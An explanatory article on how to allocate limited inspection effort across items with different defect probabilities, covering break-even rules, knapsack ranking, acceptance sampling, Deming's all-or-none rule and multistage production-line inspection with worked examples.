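# Allocating limited inspection across items with different chances of being defective

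## The problem of choosing what to check

Inspection allocation is the problem of deciding which of many things to check for defects, and how carefully, when there is too little time or money to check them all. Factories face this problem when they inspect parts and shipments, tax authorities when they audit returns, and organisations that use AI when they have people review its outputs before anyone relies on them. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to practical decisions, have published models of the problem since at least the 1960s.

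Restaurant inspection in Chicago is one example. According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, three dozen inspectors cover more than 15,000 food establishments, or nearly 470 each. About 15 percent of inspections find at least one critical violation, typically food kept at the wrong temperature, and a restaurant with a broken refrigerator may serve customers for weeks before it is inspected. The city's analysts therefore estimated how likely each establishment was to have a critical violation, and tested whether inspectors would find violations sooner by visiting the likeliest offenders first. In September and October 2014, inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in the usual order. They found critical violations at 258, including 141 (55 percent) in the first half of the period. If inspectors had made the same visits in order of estimated likelihood, they would have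 reached 178 of the 258 (69 percent) in the first half of the work, and found violations about a week earlier on average.

An *item* is whatever the inspector checks as a unit, here one restaurant. Its *defect probability*, p, is the chance, judged before checking, that it is defective. A *check*, or inspection, takes time or money and may find a defect, so that someone can repair or remove it. The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that a check finds a defect when there is one, so an inspector who overlooks one faulty refrigerator in five has a d of 0.8. An *escape* is a defect that gets through because nobody checked the item or because the check missed it. The *escape loss*, L, is the harm from one escape, which for a restaurant might be an outbreak of food poisoning. The *review budget* is the total time, money or number of checks available.

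Chicago's analysts ranked restaurants by p alone. That is the obvious thing to do, and it is correct only under rather special conditions.

### The break-even rule for one item

Take a single item and a check that costs c, in the same units as L. Leaving the item alone costs p × L on average. Checking it costs c for certain and still leaves a chance p × (1 − d) that a defect slips past the check, for an average total of c + p × (1 − d) × L. The check is the cheaper course when

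c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

The left side is the loss that the check prevents on average. Solving for p gives the *break-even defect probability*, at which the check costs exactly as much as the loss it is expected to prevent:

p* = c / (d × L).

Suppose a check costs 10, catches 80 percent of defects and guards against a loss of 500. The break-even probability is 10 / (0.8 × 500), or 2.5 percent. A perfect check would lower it to 2 percent, and with the original check, a loss of 5,000 would lower it to 0.25 percent. If the loss were only 12, the result would be above 1, so the check would cost more than it saved on average, even for an item that was certainly defective. If repairing a detected defect also costs money, the formula uses L minus the repair cost in place of L.

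If there is enough money to carry out every worthwhile check, there is no need to rank them. The cost–benefit note *322. NPV versus BCR part 1* makes the equivalent point about public projects: an agency without a budget limit should fund everything whose benefits exceed its costs. Items with identical figures also get the same decision, which is the basic idea behind the all-or-none rule that Lindsay and Bishop (1964) extended to production lines in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*.

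### Ranking items under a budget

A budget changes the question, because a check that pays for itself may still crowd out a better one. Let c now stand for the minutes a check takes. The reviewer wants to choose the checks that prevent the largest total of p × d × L without using more minutes than there are. The figure to compare across items is the *review value*, the loss a check is expected to prevent per unit of checking cost:

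p × d × L / c.

To see why, suppose for now that a reviewer can check part of an item and get a proportionate part of the benefit. If the reviewer is spending time on an item worth 1 per minute while an item worth 3 per minute still needs checking, moving one minute from the first to the second prevents an additional loss of 2. The reviewer can keep making such improvements unless they have already worked down the list from the highest ratio until the time is gone.

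Ranking by p alone gives the same order as ranking by p × d × L / c when d × L / c is the same for every item. Chicago came close to assuming this in its food inspection model, which in effect treated L and c as constants. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) points out that the city's model combined 14 kinds of critical violation into a single yes-or-no outcome, and that its simulation allowed the same number of inspections every day.

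A small example shows what can happen when they are not. A reviewer has five items and 40 minutes for checking, and the checks never miss a defect (d = 1).

| Item | p | L | Minutes | Loss prevented (p × L) | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 100 | 30 | 30 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.05 | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.10 | 200 | 5 | 20 | 4.0 |
| D | 0.50 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
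| E | 0.02 | 500 | 25 | 10 | 0.4 |

A reviewer who ranks by p alone checks D and then A, which takes all 40 minutes and prevents an expected loss of 38. A reviewer who ranks by the ratio in the last column starts with C and B, which take 25 minutes. A is next but needs 30 minutes, and only 15 remain, so the reviewer skips it and checks D. These three checks prevent an expected loss of 78 and leave five minutes unused. The expected loss with no checks would be 118, so ranking by p leaves 80 and ranking by the ratio leaves 40.

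### What one more minute is worth

If the reviewer could split A, the 15 minutes left after checking C and B would cover half of it, and the total loss prevented would be 85. Time would run out during A, so A's ratio, 1.0, is the cutoff ratio. One extra minute would go to A and prevent a loss of 1.0, so the cutoff ratio is also the value of one more minute of checking.

Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, worked this out for public agencies choosing among projects. They call the cutoff the critical ratio and identify it with the shadow price of the budget, which is the benefit that one more unit of budget would bring. They also show that an agency would select the same projects if it dropped the budget limit and instead charged each project this price for the resources it uses. The budget rule for inspection is therefore the one-item rule with time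 valued at the cutoff ratio, λ. An item deserves a check when p × d × L > λ × c, so its break-even probability is λ × c / (d × L).

At λ = 1.0, the break-even probability is 2 percent for B and 62.5 percent for D. B has a 5 percent chance of being defective, which is well above its threshold. D is the item most likely to be defective, but it falls below its threshold, and the 40-minute plan includes it only because A does not fit. The cutoff also helps in setting the budget. If reviewing time costs 0.50 per minute, the organisation should buy more than 40 minutes. If it costs 3 per minute, only C is worth checking and 40 minutes is too much.

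### Items that cannot be split

A partial check is often useless. For example, an auditor who stops before reaching the falsified invoice has found no fraud. When each check must be done completely or not at all, choosing what to check is a 0-1 knapsack problem, the problem of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of whole objects. Martello and Toth's textbook chapter *0-1 Knapsack problem* credits George Dantzig with showing in 1957 that ranking objects by value per unit of capacity gives the best selection when the objects can be divided. For whole objects, the ranking is a good heuristic but can miss the best set.

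In the example above, the ranking happens to work, since no other set of checks that fits into 40 minutes prevents more than 78. With 50 minutes, the ranking still leads to C, B and D, but A and B together would take exactly 50 minutes and prevent 80. With 20 minutes, the ranking does much worse, because the reviewer checks C first, has too little time left for B, and checks D instead. This prevents 28, while B alone would have prevented 50.

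Martello and Toth show that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large, but that the reviewer can limit it by comparing the ranked selection with the single most valuable item that fits and taking the better of the two. The result is always worth at least half of the optimum. The items that the reviewer takes in ratio order before reaching one that no longer fits, together with that item, are worth at least as much as the best divisible plan, which is worth at least as much as the best plan with whole items. Either the items already taken or the one that no longer fits must therefore be worth at least half of the optimum. In the 20-minute case, this method selects B.

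By the same argument, the shortfall is at most the value of the first item that does not fit. A reviewer with hundreds of short checks to choose from therefore loses little by following the ranking, while one with a handful of long checks should compare the combinations directly. Because items must be checked whole, extra time helps only when it is enough to allow a better combination. In the example, going from 40 to 49 minutes adds nothing, but with 55 minutes the reviewer can check A, B and C and prevent 100.

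### How much the ranking matters in practice

Tax audits offer unusually good evidence because the United States Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some returns at random and so learns what it would otherwise have missed. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used about 72,000 of these random audits to simulate different ways of choosing returns. With the number of audits fixed, ranking returns by the predicted probability of a misreport recovered about $3 billion a year. Ranking them by the predicted amount recovered about $10 billion, even though the share of audits that found nothing rose from 3.5 to 23.3 percent. A high hit rate can therefore mean that inspections are finding mostly small defects.

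They then fixed spending at $125 million and let the cost of audits vary. Ranking returns by probability alone recovered $3.7 billion. Ranking them by amount alone recovered only $2.2 billion, because the largest misreports are in returns that are expensive to audit, so correcting for L while ignoring c can be worse than correcting for neither. Dividing by the cost of the audit raised the recovery to $19.0 billion for probability and $21.1 billion for amount.

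A serious drawback is that the most profitable audits fell almost entirely on people with lower incomes. The IRS can audit them cheaply by post, while audits in the top tenth of incomes cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest. Black and colleagues acknowledge that their cost figure covers the agency's time but not the burden on the taxpayer, so the ranking is efficient only with respect to the costs and losses it includes.

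Software testing shows a similar gap. Guo, Shepperd and Li (2024), in *Improving classifier-based effort-aware software defect prediction by reducing ranking errors*, compared rankings on 72 data sets, using lines of code to measure checking effort. Inspecting 20 percent of the code found on average 15 percent of the defective components when they ranked by probability, and 59 percent when they ranked by probability per line. A crude rule that ignores probability and takes the smallest components first found 63 percent. That result partly reflects the scoring, which counts every defective component equally, however much harm it would do, and so favours components that are quick to check. The crude rule also gave more false alarms, with a tester inspecting about 21 sound components before finding the first defective one, compared with 13 for probability per line and two for probability alone.

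### Assumptions that later work drops

The ranking treats the defect probabilities as known, but small errors in them can change the order, particularly when p is close to zero. Guo and colleagues note that predicting 0.01 instead of 0.02 is a negligible error for most purposes, but it halves the item's ratio and can push a quick check behind a very long one. They therefore keep every predicted probability at or above 0.05, which raised the average share of defective components found from 59 to 60.5 percent.

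Another assumption is that checks are reliable. The formula allows for d below 1, but someone has to know what d is, and the formula ignores the cost of rejecting a sound item by mistake. Genta, Galetto and Franceschini (2020), in *Inspection procedures in manufacturing processes*, observe that some models assume inspectors neither miss defects nor reject sound items. Kannan and colleagues report that, in Chicago's records, one group of inspectors found critical violations in 40.6 percent of visits and another in 2.4 percent. Either the groups visited very different restaurants or they differed in strictness. The records cannot show which, because they include a violation only if it exists and the inspector cites it. The group that had made the previous visit was nevertheless the strongest predictor in the city's model, so a restaurant's place in the queue depended partly on which group had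 last inspected it.

The ranking also assumes that the items are independent. Expected losses can still be added up when defects tend to occur together, but finding a defect in one part from a worn machine raises the probability that the next part from that machine is defective. A reviewer who fixes the whole list in advance does not use that information.

The last assumption, that inspection does not affect the defects themselves, fails in workplaces. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied a programme in which the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose some of its inspections at random, and found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries, a drop of 9 percent, over the following five years. OSHA and its state partners inspect fewer than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee each year (Johnson,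 Levine and Toffel, 2024, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*), and OSHA has tended to pick those with bad past records. By the 2023 estimates, it could have averted up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would reduce injuries most. Choosing those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well, which suggests that ranking by expected harm can still work well when inspection has some effect on the defects. But these inspections reduced injuries, whereas a supplier who learns which shipments the buyer never opens has a reason to put more defective items in them.

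## Sampling inspection and the all-or-none rule, 1943 to 1994

Ranking items by review value requires a defect probability for each one. A factory that receives a crate of 1,000 identical bolts has no reason to suspect one bolt more than another, and may have only a rough idea of how many are bad. From the 1940s, the standard method was to test some of the bolts and use the result to decide what to do with the rest. The statisticians who developed it soon found that, under some conditions, testing some bolts gives no information about the others.

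### Accepting or rejecting a whole lot

A lot is a batch that the buyer accepts or rejects as a unit. In lot acceptance sampling, an inspector draws a random sample from the lot, counts the defects, and accepts the lot if the count is no higher than a fixed acceptance number. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the method as a compromise between checking everything and checking nothing. Its example is wartime ammunition, where testing every bullet would leave none to ship and testing none would risk failures in battle.

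When a test does no damage, inspectors can also check every item in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones, while accepted lots go out as they are. Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, describes how Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of the Bell Telephone system did this. The average outgoing quality is the fraction of items still defective after this process, averaged over many lots, so a lower figure is better.

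Suppose each lot contains 1,000 items, the inspector samples 50 of them, and the acceptance number is one. If items are defective independently, the plan performs as follows.

| Defective before inspection | Lots accepted | Items checked | Defective after inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 13% | 0.87% |
| 3% | 56% | 47% | 1.58% |
| 5% | 28% | 73% | 1.33% |
| 10% | 3% | 97% | 0.32% |

The last column peaks at about 1.6 percent, when 3.2 percent of incoming items are defective. This peak is the average outgoing quality limit (AOQL), the worst long-run average defect rate a buyer can expect. Very bad lots come out cleaner than mediocre ones because inspectors reject nearly all of them and then check every item. Girshick objects that this full inspection is wasteful when the buyer could have tolerated a defect rate at the limit.

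### Dodge's plan for continuous production

In 1943 Dodge published a plan for inspecting items on a conveyor belt, which has no natural lots. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) sets out the plan step by step. The inspector first checks every item until i items in a row are sound, where i is called the clearing number. The inspector then checks only a fraction f of the items. As soon as one of these is defective, the inspector goes back to checking every item until another i in a row are sound.

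If each item is defective with the same probability p, and q = 1 − p, the inspector has to check (1 − q^i) / (p × q^i) items on average to see i sound ones in a row. The sampling that follows lasts for 1 / (f × p) items on average, since one checked item in every 1/p is defective and the inspector checks only a fraction f. Dividing the items checked in both phases by all the items that pass gives

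share checked = f / (f + (1 − f) × q^i).

The outgoing defect rate is the incoming rate, p, times the share of items not checked. In a plan with i = 50 and f = 1/10, the inspector checks every item until 50 in a row are good, then checks one in ten until a defect turns up. If 1 percent of items are defective, full checking lasts for about 65 items at a time and sampling for about 1,000, so the inspector checks 16 percent of the output. If 5 percent are defective, the phases last for about 240 and 200 items, and the inspector checks 59 percent. Under this plan, the outgoing rate never exceeds about 2.2 percent, whatever the value of p.

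That limit depends on the process being in statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) define as every item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. Without control, the same plan can do much worse. Suppose that all items are sound while the inspector is checking everything, and all are defective once sampling begins. If the inspector checks each item with probability 1/10 during sampling, nine defective items get through on average before the inspector catches one. The inspector then checks the next 50 items, which are all sound. On average, nine of every 60 items are therefore defective and get through, or 15 percent. Derman and colleagues therefore derived the limit for Dodge's plan without assuming control.

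Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz had already published plans in 1945 that limit the long-run defect rate however the defects are arranged. *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control* (Girshick, 1954) describes a later plan of this type, used at the US Census Bureau to control punch-card errors. A checker examines one card at random from each run of 20 until the 16th error, then reviews how many cards have been checked. If finding 16 errors took at least 400 checked cards, the work is acceptable, and the checker moves to one card in 50. If it took only 300, the checker examines every one of the next 20 × (400 − 300) = 2,000 cards. The long-run error rate cannot exceed 3.8 percent, whatever the order of the errors. This limit applies only to the average, and Girshick had warned in 1948 that some stretches of output could still be very poor if the defects were unevenly spread.

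### Switching between normal and tightened inspection

The US military standard MIL-STD-105D, issued in 1963, applied a similar idea to lots by making the strictness of inspection depend on the supplier's recent record. Brown and Rutemiller describe the rules in *An Analysis of the Long Range Operating Characteristics of the MIL-STD-105D Sampling*. Inspection starts at the normal level. If the inspector rejects two out of any five consecutive lots, inspection tightens, which usually means the same sample size with a lower acceptance number. Normal inspection resumes after five accepted lots in a row. If ten consecutive lots remain under tightened inspection, sampling ends. An optional reduced level, with much smaller samples, is open to suppliers with ten accepted lots in a row and few enough defects in them.

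The buyer chooses a plan by setting an acceptable quality level (AQL), a defect rate at which the plan should accept the great majority of lots. Japanese manufacturers complained that the switching rules were too severe on suppliers who met the AQL. Brown and Rutemiller calculated acceptance rates for an AQL of 0.4 percent with all three levels in use. Of the plans they examined, the one with the smallest samples would accept 83 percent of lots from a supplier exactly at the AQL, and the one with the largest would accept 98 percent. At three times the AQL, the same two plans would accept 40 and 13 percent, respectively. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, notes that most people take the name to mean the highest defect rate an accepted lot can have, although a plan with an AQL of 1 percent may accept half the lots that are 10 percent defective.

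Brown and Rutemiller made their calculations for a process with a fixed p. If the buyer knows p, a run of rejected lots is due to chance and does not help predict the next lot. Switching rules are useful when quality drifts, or when the buyer does not know how good it is.

### What a sample says about the remainder

Alexander Mood proved a sharper version of this point in 1943, in the journal that published Dodge's plan that year. If each item is defective independently with a known, fixed probability p, the number of defective items in a sample gives no information about the number in the rest of the lot.

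Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, gives the proof in full, and its main step is short. A lot of N items contains X defects, of which r are in a sample of n. Write C(n, r) for the number of ways of choosing r items from n. The lot contains X defects with probability

C(N, X) × p^X × q^(N−X),

and, given X, the sample contains r of them with probability

C(n, r) × C(N−n, X−r) / C(N, X).

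Multiplying the two cancels C(N, X) and leaves

[C(n, r) × p^r × q^(n−r)] × [C(N−n, X−r) × p^(X−r) × q^(N−n−X+r)].

The left bracket is the probability of r defects among the n sampled items. The right bracket is the probability of X − r defects among the other N − n items. For any given number of defects among those other items, this probability is the same whatever r is, so the two counts are independent.

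Barnett was correcting an article that had taken this to mean samples are worthless. A sample carries information about the whole lot because it is part of the lot. With N = 1,000, n = 100 and p = 2 percent, the expected number of defects in the lot is 18 after a clean sample and 24 after a sample with six defects. The expected number in the 900 unchecked items is 18 either way. If the inspector replaces the six defective items with ones that have passed testing, the sample no longer helps to predict how many defects the buyer will receive.

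This changes how to read the table for lot acceptance sampling. When 3 percent of items were defective, the plan reduced the outgoing defect rate to 1.58 percent by checking 47 percent of all items. But the unchecked items in accepted lots were no better than those in rejected lots, so checking a random 47 percent of items would have achieved the same result.

The number of defects in the sample is not independent of the number in the remainder when quality varies from lot to lot, because a bad sample then suggests a bad lot. The two numbers are negatively correlated when the buyer knows exactly how many defects the lot contains, since each defect in the sample leaves one fewer in the remainder.

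### Deming's rule

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who had taught quality control in Japan since 1950, popularised a rule for managers that follows from Mood's result. Deming, in *Fuera de crisis*, the Spanish edition of his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, writes k1 for the cost of checking one item and k2 for the extra cost of a defective item that gets into production. The factory must replace a defective item whether it finds it early or late, so that cost is the same under every policy and can be left out. Checking n items out of N then costs, on average,

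n × k1 + (N − n) × p × k2 = N × p × k2 + n × (k1 − p × k2).

This is a straight line in n, so the minimum is at one end. If p is below k1/k2, each check adds to the total, so the factory should check nothing. If p is above k1/k2, each check reduces the total, so it should check everything. At exactly k1/k2, the number of checks makes no difference. Checking a sample first doesn't help the factory decide about the rest, because by Mood's result the remaining items still have the same p. The threshold is the break-even probability for a single item and a perfect check, with k1 as c and k2 as L.

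Deming applies the rule to cases from his own and his colleagues' work.

| Item | k1 | k2 | k1/k2 | p | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits for televisions | $0.30 | $30 | 1% | 0.015% | Check none |
| Subassemblies | $24 | $780 | 3.1% | 2% | Check none |
| Coated rods | $0.07 | $15 | 0.47% | 1% | Check all |
| Bank transactions | $0.25 | $500 | 0.05% | 0.1% or more | Check all |

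The television maker wasted 29.6 cents per circuit by checking every one. On a set with 60 circuits, that came to nearly $18, almost a tenth of the cost of making the set. For the rods, checking every one costs about 7 cents per rod, while checking none costs 15.

Deming used such figures to attack MIL-STD-105D, which does not require any cost figures for choosing a plan. He is right that a plan chosen without them can cost far more than the cheapest policy. For the rods, a plan that accepted most lots when 1 percent of the rods were defective would cost nearly twice as much as checking every rod. His claim about the subassemblies is too strong. He writes that using the standard would double the minimum cost, but on his figures even testing every unit costs $24, which is 54 percent more than the $15.60 for testing none, and a sampling plan would cost something in between.

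The bank's case is also closer to break-even than the table suggests. Deming remarks that a person verifying such work may find only half the errors. If so, the break-even probability doubles to 0.1 percent, the lowest error rate the bank could expect. At that rate, checking every transaction would only just pay for itself.

### Objections to the rule

Baudin accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can determine k2, since the largest part of it is damage to the company's reputation. Deming concedes that no one can estimate the business lost through unhappy customers. This uncertainty matters less for the television circuits, where k2 would have to be $2,000 instead of $30 to justify checking, than for the subassemblies, where $1,200 instead of $780 would reverse the decision.

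A more basic objection is that the process may not be stable. Deming (1975) wrote in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* that statistical control is "not a natural state for a manufacturing process" but an achievement, which a factory reaches by finding and removing special causes of variation one at a time. Some factories never reach it. In 1985 Papadakis, who supervised quality systems and inspection technology at a manufacturer, analysed several cases from industry. The rule had correctly identified where full checking saved money, but in several of them the process did not improve enough, even over a long period, for the factory to stop, so full checking remained necessary indefinitely.

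A rule based on the average p offers no protection against outliers. The engineers who designed the classical sampling plans had also considered processes that go wrong, and according to Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, they included limits on quality to provide that protection.

Deming's advice is less rigid than the formula. The rule does not require stability if every lot is clearly on one side of k1/k2, and it costs little if only a few lots are on the wrong side. He also warns against choosing no inspection out of ignorance, and wants buyers to keep looking at small samples and plotting the results, preferably with the supplier. The purpose of these samples is to show whether p has changed, not to decide what to do with a single lot.

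Mood's independence fails when quality swings widely and unpredictably around the threshold, which Deming calls a state of chaos. Although Deming is the best-known opponent of acceptance sampling, the rules he recommends for this case include a sampling plan. His student Joyce Orsini worked them out in 1982. The buyer checks everything when k2 is at least 1,000 times k1, and nothing when k2 is less than 10 times k1. In between, the buyer tests 200 items from each lot and checks the rest only if at least one is defective.

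Even with a stable process, someone has to estimate p, which is hard when defects are rare. Deming calculates that if one part in 5,000 is defective, an inspector would have to check 80,000 parts to find about 16 defects. The estimate would still have a standard error of 25 percent, and the process may have changed by the time the inspector finished.

### How far the rule extends

Scott Vander Wiel and Stephen Vardeman proved in *A Discussion of All-or-None Inspection Policies* (1994) that all-or-none policies are optimal for a wide range of problems with a stable process. These include problems where inspectors make errors, provided the errors are independent from item to item.

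A simple cost model shows why errors of this kind make no difference to the form of the policy. Let a be the chance that an inspector rejects a sound item and w the cost of doing so. Checking is worthwhile when

c + (1 − p) × a × w < p × d × L,

which puts the break-even probability at

p* = (c + a × w) / (d × L + a × w).

With a check that costs 10, a detection probability of 0.8 and an escape loss of 500, the threshold was 2.5 percent. If the inspector also rejects 5 percent of sound items at a cost of 40 each, the threshold rises to 3.0 percent. It rises equally for every item, and the result on one item does not change the calculation for the next, so the buyer still checks all of them or none. Lindsay and Bishop's all-or-none theorem for production lines also relies on known, fixed probabilities.

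Vander Wiel and Vardeman identified two exceptions, one of which is a different cost structure. Deming's total cost is a straight line in the number of items checked because each check costs the same and each missed defect does the same harm. But a machine might have two identical parts and fail only if both are defective. Suppose each part is defective with probability 0.1, a failure costs 500 and a check costs 1. Checking neither part costs 0.1 × 0.1 × 500 = 5 on average. Checking one and replacing it if necessary costs 1, because the machine then has at least one sound part. Checking both costs 2. The best policy is therefore to check only one part, even though the two are identical.

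The line also stops being straight if inspectors become less careful as the workload grows, because the detection probability then depends on how many items they check. Girshick observed in a 1954 report that the size of the task usually makes full inspection inefficient and careless.

### When checks are informative

The other exception arises when the buyer does not know p, because Mood's result requires p to be known. Each checked item is then evidence about p, and therefore about the items still in the crate.

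A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe a buyer's uncertainty about a new supplier whose defect rate is constant but unknown. Its two parameters behave like counts of defective and sound items already seen. Beta(1, 9) has a mean of 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. After r defects in n checks, it becomes Beta(1 + r, 9 + n − r), with a mean of (1 + r) / (10 + n). If a check costs 1 and never misses a defect, and an escape costs 20, the break-even probability is 0.05.

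The mean starts at 0.10, so the buyer begins to check. If the first 20 items are all sound, the mean falls to 1/30, or 0.033, and checking stops. If two of the 20 are defective, the mean is 3/30, still 0.10, and checking continues. The buyer may therefore check all of the crate or very little of it, depending on how many of the first items are defective.

For a lot of 1,000 items, checking none would cost 2,000 on average and checking all would cost 1,000. Now suppose that the buyer checks 20 items and then decides about the other 980. The chance that all 20 are sound is 9/29, or 31 percent, and in that case each unchecked item carries an expected loss of 20/30, or 0.67. With even one defect, the mean is at least 0.067 and the buyer checks the rest at a cost of 1 each. The average total is

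20 + 0.31 × 980 × 0.67 + 0.69 × 980 × 1 ≈ 899,

which is 10 percent less than checking everything. Starting with 100 items instead of 20 lowers it to about 845. A buyer who somehow knew p in advance would pay about 803, so the larger sample captures most of what there is to gain.

The buyer can also decide after each item whether to continue. Eleven sound items in a row would bring the mean below 0.05, but stopping there can be premature. If the twelfth were defective, the mean would jump to 2/22, or 0.09, and the buyer would want to check the rest of the lot. When many items remain, a few more checks can be worthwhile even if they cost more than they are expected to save directly. An exact solution works backwards from the last item, comparing stopping with continuing at every point. *Optimal Inspection Policy in Sequential Screening* uses this method for a related problem, in which an inspector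 who stops must reject the remaining items instead of accepting them. A buyer who is learning many probabilities at once has to make the same comparison across several kinds of item.

The more a buyer already knows, the less they learn from each check. A buyer who starts from Beta(100, 900) has the same mean of 0.10 but the equivalent of 1,000 earlier observations. Twenty sound items lower the mean only to 0.098, so the buyer continues checking, as Deming's rule recommends. Baudin gives the example of a supplier with a much longer record, three defects in a million units. The next lot of 1,000 has a 99.6 percent chance of containing no defects. To raise that to 99.8 percent, the buyer would have to check 510 of the units and find them all sound.

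## Where to inspect on a production line, 1964 to 1999

Unlike a buyer, who has one opportunity to inspect a product, a manufacturer can inspect it after any operation on the production line. Checking early catches a defect before anyone does more work on the unit, but checking late covers several operations at once. Glenn Lindsay and Albert Bishop of Ohio State University modelled this choice in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*. Raviv (2012), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit*, dates the research on the subject from their paper.

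### A line with three stages

In Lindsay and Bishop's model, units pass through a fixed sequence of stages. Each stage has its own defect probability and a possible inspection point after it. The manager decides where to inspect and what fraction of the units to check at each point. A *Lindsay-type model* is any model that places inspection along a process whose defect probabilities are known and fixed.

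Suppose a line has three stages, which cause repairable defects with probabilities of 2, 10 and 4 percent. A check costs 1 per unit and finds every defect made since the last check. Repairing a defect costs 5 straight after the stage that caused it, plus 10 for each stage of delay, since workers then have to take more of the unit apart. Each escape costs 50. If the manager checks either all the units or none of them at each point, there are eight possible plans, with these average costs per unit:

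| Inspect after | Checks | Repairs | Escapes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stage | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Stage 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| Stage 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Stage 3 | 1 | 2.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Stages 1 and 3 | 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Stages 2 and 3 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| All three stages | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.8 |

The cheapest plan is to inspect after stages 2 and 3. If the factory can afford only one inspection point, the best place is after stage 3. Inspecting only after stage 1 costs slightly more than not inspecting, because the check costs 1 and prevents an average loss of 0.02 × (50 − 5) = 0.9.

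The value of a check depends on whether another one follows. The last check saves 45 for each defect it finds, so it breaks even at 1/45, or 2.2 defects per 100 units. A check followed by another one stage later saves only the 10 for delayed repair, so it breaks even at 10 defects per 100 units. By the end of stage 2, there are 12 defects per 100 units, so a check there pays for itself even though the next one would have found the same defects. After stage 1 there are only 2 per 100, too few to justify a check. Deming's criterion assigns one fixed cost to a missed defect, so it cannot be applied to each inspection point separately.

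### Why the best fraction is none or all

The table leaves out plans that check, say, half the units after stage 2. To see why the manager can ignore them, let f1, f2 and f3 be the fractions of units that inspectors check after each stage, choosing the units at random each time. A defect from stage 1 costs 5 if an inspector finds it after stage 1, 15 after stage 2, 25 after stage 3, and 50 if it escapes. Adding up all the costs gives an average per unit of

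f1 + f2 + f3
+ 0.02 × [5f1 + 15(1 − f1)f2 + 25(1 − f1)(1 − f2)f3 + 50(1 − f1)(1 − f2)(1 − f3)]
+ 0.10 × [5f2 + 15(1 − f2)f3 + 50(1 − f2)(1 − f3)]
+ 0.04 × [5f3 + 50(1 − f3)].

This formula multiplies different fractions together but never multiplies a fraction by itself. So if the manager holds two of them fixed and varies the third, the cost follows a straight line and is lowest when the third is zero or one.

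For example, checking half the units at every point costs 4.79. If the manager still checks half the units after stages 1 and 2, checking none after stage 3 costs 6.13 and checking all of them costs 3.45, so the manager should check them all. The same comparison then shows that checking no units after stage 1 lowers the cost to 3.10, and that checking all of them after stage 2 lowers it to 3.00.

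The argument works for any number of stages. Given any plan with fractions between zero and one, the manager can change each of them in turn to zero or one without raising the cost, so some plan with only zeros and ones is at least as good. Mathematicians call such a plan an extreme point because it lies at a corner of the set of possible plans. Changing one fraction at a time may not lead to the cheapest corner, however, so the manager still has to compare the corners.

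White (1966), in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, found conditions under which the same result holds when the inspector replaces the defective units in a batch with sound ones. According to Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, Lindsay and Bishop had proved the result for irreparable defects and White for repairable ones. Trippi thought it would relieve production managers, since checking every unit at intermediate stages already seemed common in industry.

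### Plans as routes through a network

A line with N stages has 2^N corner plans. The eight plans for three stages are easy to list, but 48 stages have about 280 trillion. Dynamic programming avoids the list by solving a series of smaller problems and keeping only the best answer to each. It works well here because every inspection removes all the defects made so far, so costs further down the line depend only on where the last inspection took place.

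White (1969), in *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort*, turned this into a problem of finding the shortest route through a network. The network has a node for the start of the line, one for each stage and one for the end. An arc from m to n means "inspect at n, having last inspected at m", and its length is the cost that this adds. A route from start to end is a complete inspection plan, and the shortest route is the cheapest plan. For the three-stage line, the arcs have these lengths:

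| Last inspection | Next after stage 1 | Next after stage 2 | Next after stage 3 | No further inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| After stage 1 | – | 1.5 | 2.7 | 7.0 |
| After stage 2 | – | – | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| After stage 3 | – | – | – | 0 |

For example, the arc from stage 1 to stage 3 costs 2.7: 1 for the check, 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 for repairing stage 2 defects one stage late, and 0.04 × 5 = 0.2 for repairing stage 3 defects immediately.

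Write V(n) for the lowest cost of any plan up to and including an inspection at n, and c(m, n) for the length of an arc. Then V(start) = 0 and

V(n) = the smallest value of V(m) + c(m, n) over all earlier points m.

Working along the line gives V(1) = 1.1. V(2) is the smaller of 1.8 and 1.1 + 1.5, so it is 1.8. V(3) is the smallest of 3.2, 1.1 + 2.7 and 1.8 + 1.2, so it is 3.0. The total at the end of the line is 8.0, 8.1, 3.8 or 3.0, depending on where the last inspection was. Tracing back from the lowest total, 3.0, gives inspections after stages 2 and 3. A line with 48 stages needs only 1,225 arcs.

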